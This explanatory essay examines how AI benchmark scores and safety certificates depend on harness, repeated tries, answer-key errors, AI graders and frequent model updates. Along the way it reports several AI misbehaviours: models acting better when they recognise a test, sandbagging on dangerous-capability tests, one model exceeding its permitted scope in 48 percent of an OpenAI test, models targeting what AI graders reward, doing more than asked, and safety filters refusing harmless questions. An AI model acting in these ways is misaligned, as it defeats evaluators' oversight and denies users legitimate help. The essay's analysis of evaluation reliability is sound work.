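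The two organisations had already argued about this in July. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 percent in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a much better result from keeping the reasoning and condensing old material. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one standardised approach to keep comparisons fair. By September it was publishing both kinds of result.

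Both sides had a point because the right setup depends on what someone wants to know. A buyer comparing suppliers needs the standard harness score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that harness with 81.2 percent, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that will run Astra with OpenAI's own features learns more from the adapter score. An evaluator who wants to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous should use the strongest setup available.

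A health app's name and version number roughly identify what an assessor examined. An AI badge also has to list the harness, tools and reasoning effort used in the test.

### Sixteen correct answers in a row

A result can also change when the setup stays the same, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with four closely related versions of one task. The researchers asked each model every question six times.

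They then calculated how likely a model was to answer correctly 16 times in a row, four times on each of the four versions. This is much harder than answering correctly once. If a model answers a question correctly in five of its six tries, its single-try score is 83 percent. But only five of the 15 ways to pick four of those tries avoid the wrong answer, so the chance of four correct answers is 33 percent.

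| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on one try and averaged 85.8 percent on 16 tries. Opus 5.5 trails Astra by less than 7 points in the first column of results and by 29 in the last. Part of that gap arises because safety filters blocked 1.6 percent of Opus's answers to these harmless questions, and Kelly and colleagues counted the blocked answers as failures.

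Astra's errors were unusually consistent. If they had been random, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70 percent of families (0.978^16). It did much better because it mostly failed the same few questions every time. An assessor who runs a test once will catch a fault that always appears but can easily miss one that appears in one try out of six. Across the 18 models tested, consistent and intermittent faults each caused roughly half of the shortfall.

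The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the questions are not typical of everyday use. People also make mistakes on them. Individual raters solved 90.8 percent of the original questions, and nobody tested whether the same person would succeed 16 times in a row.

For a safety badge, the number of tries can matter more than the headline score. Suppose the invented chatbot with the list of 1,000 dangerous requests refuses 98 percent of them on one try, above its 95 percent pass mark. The certificate would show 98 percent whether every request has a 2 percent chance of getting through, or the same 20 requests always get through and the other 980 never do. In the first case, someone who makes a request 16 times has a 28 percent chance of getting an answer. In the second, repeating a request doesn't change the result.

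### When the answer key is wrong

Repeating a test doesn't help if the grading is wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web. It seemed at first to have failed several more, but the experts who wrote those problems found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were all right once these were corrected. Its one remaining failure is debatable, because the solution depends partly on a play on the terms in the question.

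The researchers ran each agent only once in each setup, with and without web search. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 both times, but its results on individual problems did not fully repeat. It solved two problems only without web search and two others only with it. When it failed one of the first two with web search, it had found a relevant paper and used that paper's starting data instead of the data in the question.

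Errors in the answer key seem to be common. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked six widely used physics tests. On the three built from public sources, they examined 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed only four to the model and the rest to faulty questions, wrong reference answers or faulty grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the same quantity was written as (√6/18)P in the key.

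| Test | Questions before and after the check | GPT-5.6 Sol before | GPT-5.6 Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

These scores are averages over four attempts, except the first CritPt figure, which covers five. The physicists also removed questions, which could explain more of the increase on some tests than on others. On PHYBench, removing 13 questions could have raised the score to about 30 percent at most, so better grading must explain most of the change. On HLE-Physics, removing 86 questions could explain the whole increase if the model had failed every one of them.

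The CritPt results are the closest example of two assessors grading the same product. The testing company Artificial Analysis had reported that a model scored 32.3 percent on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues didn't have the official solutions, so they wrote their own for 56 of these problems. The model scored 82.6 percent before they changed the wording of any questions. The 14 missing problems can't explain the gap, because even if the model had failed all of them, leaving them out would have raised the first score to only about 40 percent. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. That is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing their solutions with the official ones.

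The way these mistakes are found is also biased. On four of the six tests, Ansari and colleagues checked only questions on which all of the model's attempts had been marked wrong, so a wrong answer that matched a wrong key would have stayed marked as right. ORCHA's app scores have a similar weakness, since developers are unlikely to contest a high score. In a safety test, nobody contests the dangerous mistakes, such as a harmful reply that the grader marked as safe.

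### Whether AI graders agree

AI models now do much of the grading. In Humanity's First Exam, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each answer with a reference. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3 percent of them as possibly correct or defensible. This suggests Gemini was seldom too harsh, but it doesn't show whether Gemini was too lenient, because the review didn't cover answers marked correct.

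Kelly and colleagues also had two models, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, sort 1,492 failures by cause, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. The models chose the same cause for 84 percent of the failures, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. That is far higher than the 0.13 to 0.23 for three app review websites, but sorting mistakes when the right answer is known is easier than rating an app.

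The two models agreed less about tone. Fable 5.2 labelled 19 percent of the failed answers as hedged, meaning they expressed doubt or offered alternatives, while Gemini 4 Carbon labelled 13 percent that way. App reviewers likewise agreed more about whether an app had a feature than about how good it was. Deciding whether a chatbot's reply gives dangerous help also takes some judgement, so a kappa of 0.81 for causes of error is weak evidence of how well AI graders would agree on a safety test.

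High agreement between AI graders would also be less reassuring if models learn what graders rate highly, because a second grader could easily favor the same things as the first. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes from impression rather than measurement that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at going after "what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted.

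Public verdicts on the same model can conflict as sharply as the app websites' verdicts on Peak. Mowshowitz quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6 percent on an alignment measure, four times the previous best. Much of the improvement that SemiAnalysis saw came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz thinks Astra "seems pretty misaligned" and complains that it misreads what people want and does more than they asked. Both could be right, but a badge that said only "aligned" would hide the difference.

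### What an update can change

GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, according to DoNews' *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*. The AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents usually takes four to eight weeks to obtain. A vendor that started the process the day GPT-6 Astra came out and took eight weeks would have had its certificate for 19 days when GPT-6.2 Astra was released. At that pace, four more versions would come out before the 12-month certificate expired.

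Researchers have the same difficulty. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions on 26 July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models they report on in November came out after that date. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which they had used while writing the questions, dropped out of the study because Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A product built on the old model could therefore have kept its certificate and the old model's name in its settings while the new model answered its users.

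Consecutive versions of a model can differ a lot. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 49.7 percent of question families, and Fable 5.2 did so in 73.7 percent. The share of harmless questions that went unanswered because of safety filters fell from 1.9 to 0.6 percent. The study didn't test whether the newer version had also become more willing to answer dangerous requests, which an assessor would want to know.

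Newer versions aren't better at everything, either. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's First Exam, but Dan Shipper, founder of the media company Every, found that it wrote worse. His team had tried it for weeks before its release. A company that had chosen GPT-6 Astra for its writing couldn't have relied on the higher test scores to decide whether to switch to the new version.

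A vendor can also change a product without changing its model, by adding web search, rewriting the standing instructions or switching to a different harness. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness changed GPT-6 Astra's best score by about 37 points, while the update to GPT-6.2 Astra added fewer than 8 on the standard harness. An agent's certificate should therefore lapse when the vendor makes a major change to the harness, even if the model's version number stays the same.

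### When a model recognises the test

The apps in the first NHS library presumably handled data the same way whether a patient or a researcher entered it. An AI model, however, may behave better when it detects a test, a limitation that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report.

A very good result can be hard to interpret. OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result could mean that it has learned to respect limits, or only that it recognised the test.

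Mowshowitz raises the opposite worry, that a model may deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging). This would matter most for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is the good result.

ARC Prize tests leading models on unpublished tasks and requires developers not to keep the tasks, so that a model can't have memorised the answers. But a model can still recognise that it is being tested, even if it hasn't seen the questions before. Assessors can make tests look more like ordinary work or, if the developer cooperates, compare test results with records of how the model behaves for real users.

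### Expiry dates and repeat tests

ARC Prize already offers a badge, ARC Prize Verified, for scores it has checked itself. It began verifying scores because other people's figures were often based on different data and prompts, which made them hard to compare. The rules allow the badge to appear only beside a verified score and require it to be at least 30 pixels high, but they don't set an expiry date or require the holder to name the harness.

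ARC Prize is more careful on its own website. It labels each ARC-AGI-3 result with the harness and publishes replays of the games, so a reader can see what the model did. It also publishes quickly. Its results for GPT-6 Astra came out on launch day, and its policy allows at most 30 days after a model's public release. The main weakness is that it uses a single run, so nobody can tell whether the drop from 35.2 percent with no reasoning to 17.5 percent with a little reasoning was a real effect or chance.

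Repeating a test can be expensive. The twelve results for GPT-6 Astra cost about $360,000 in total at retail prices. The cheapest cost $17,332, although ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000. But the physics test cost only $116 for Astra with web search, so its organisers could repeat it for every new version, or run it ten times to see how much the score varies. The expensive part was the experts' time writing the problems, which they wouldn't have to do again.

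Tests also go out of date and eventually have to be replaced. A solution to one of the 50 physics problems appeared in print soon after the experiments, so a later agent with web access could look it up. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and by September a model had scored 99.9 percent with the provider adapter. In that setup, the test can no longer show whether a new model is better than the last. ARC Prize plans to release a successor in early 2027.

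AIUC-1's quarterly tests and AVERI's proposal that findings lapse when an assumption fails each cover a gap in the other. With quarterly tests, GPT-6.2 Astra would have gone untested for up to two weeks if the previous test was on the day GPT-6 Astra came out, and for longer if it was later. A rule that a certificate lapses with every change would close that gap, but only if the vendor knows about the change and reports it. A vendor may not notice that its requests now go to a newer model, but a scheduled test would at least examine the model in use at the time.
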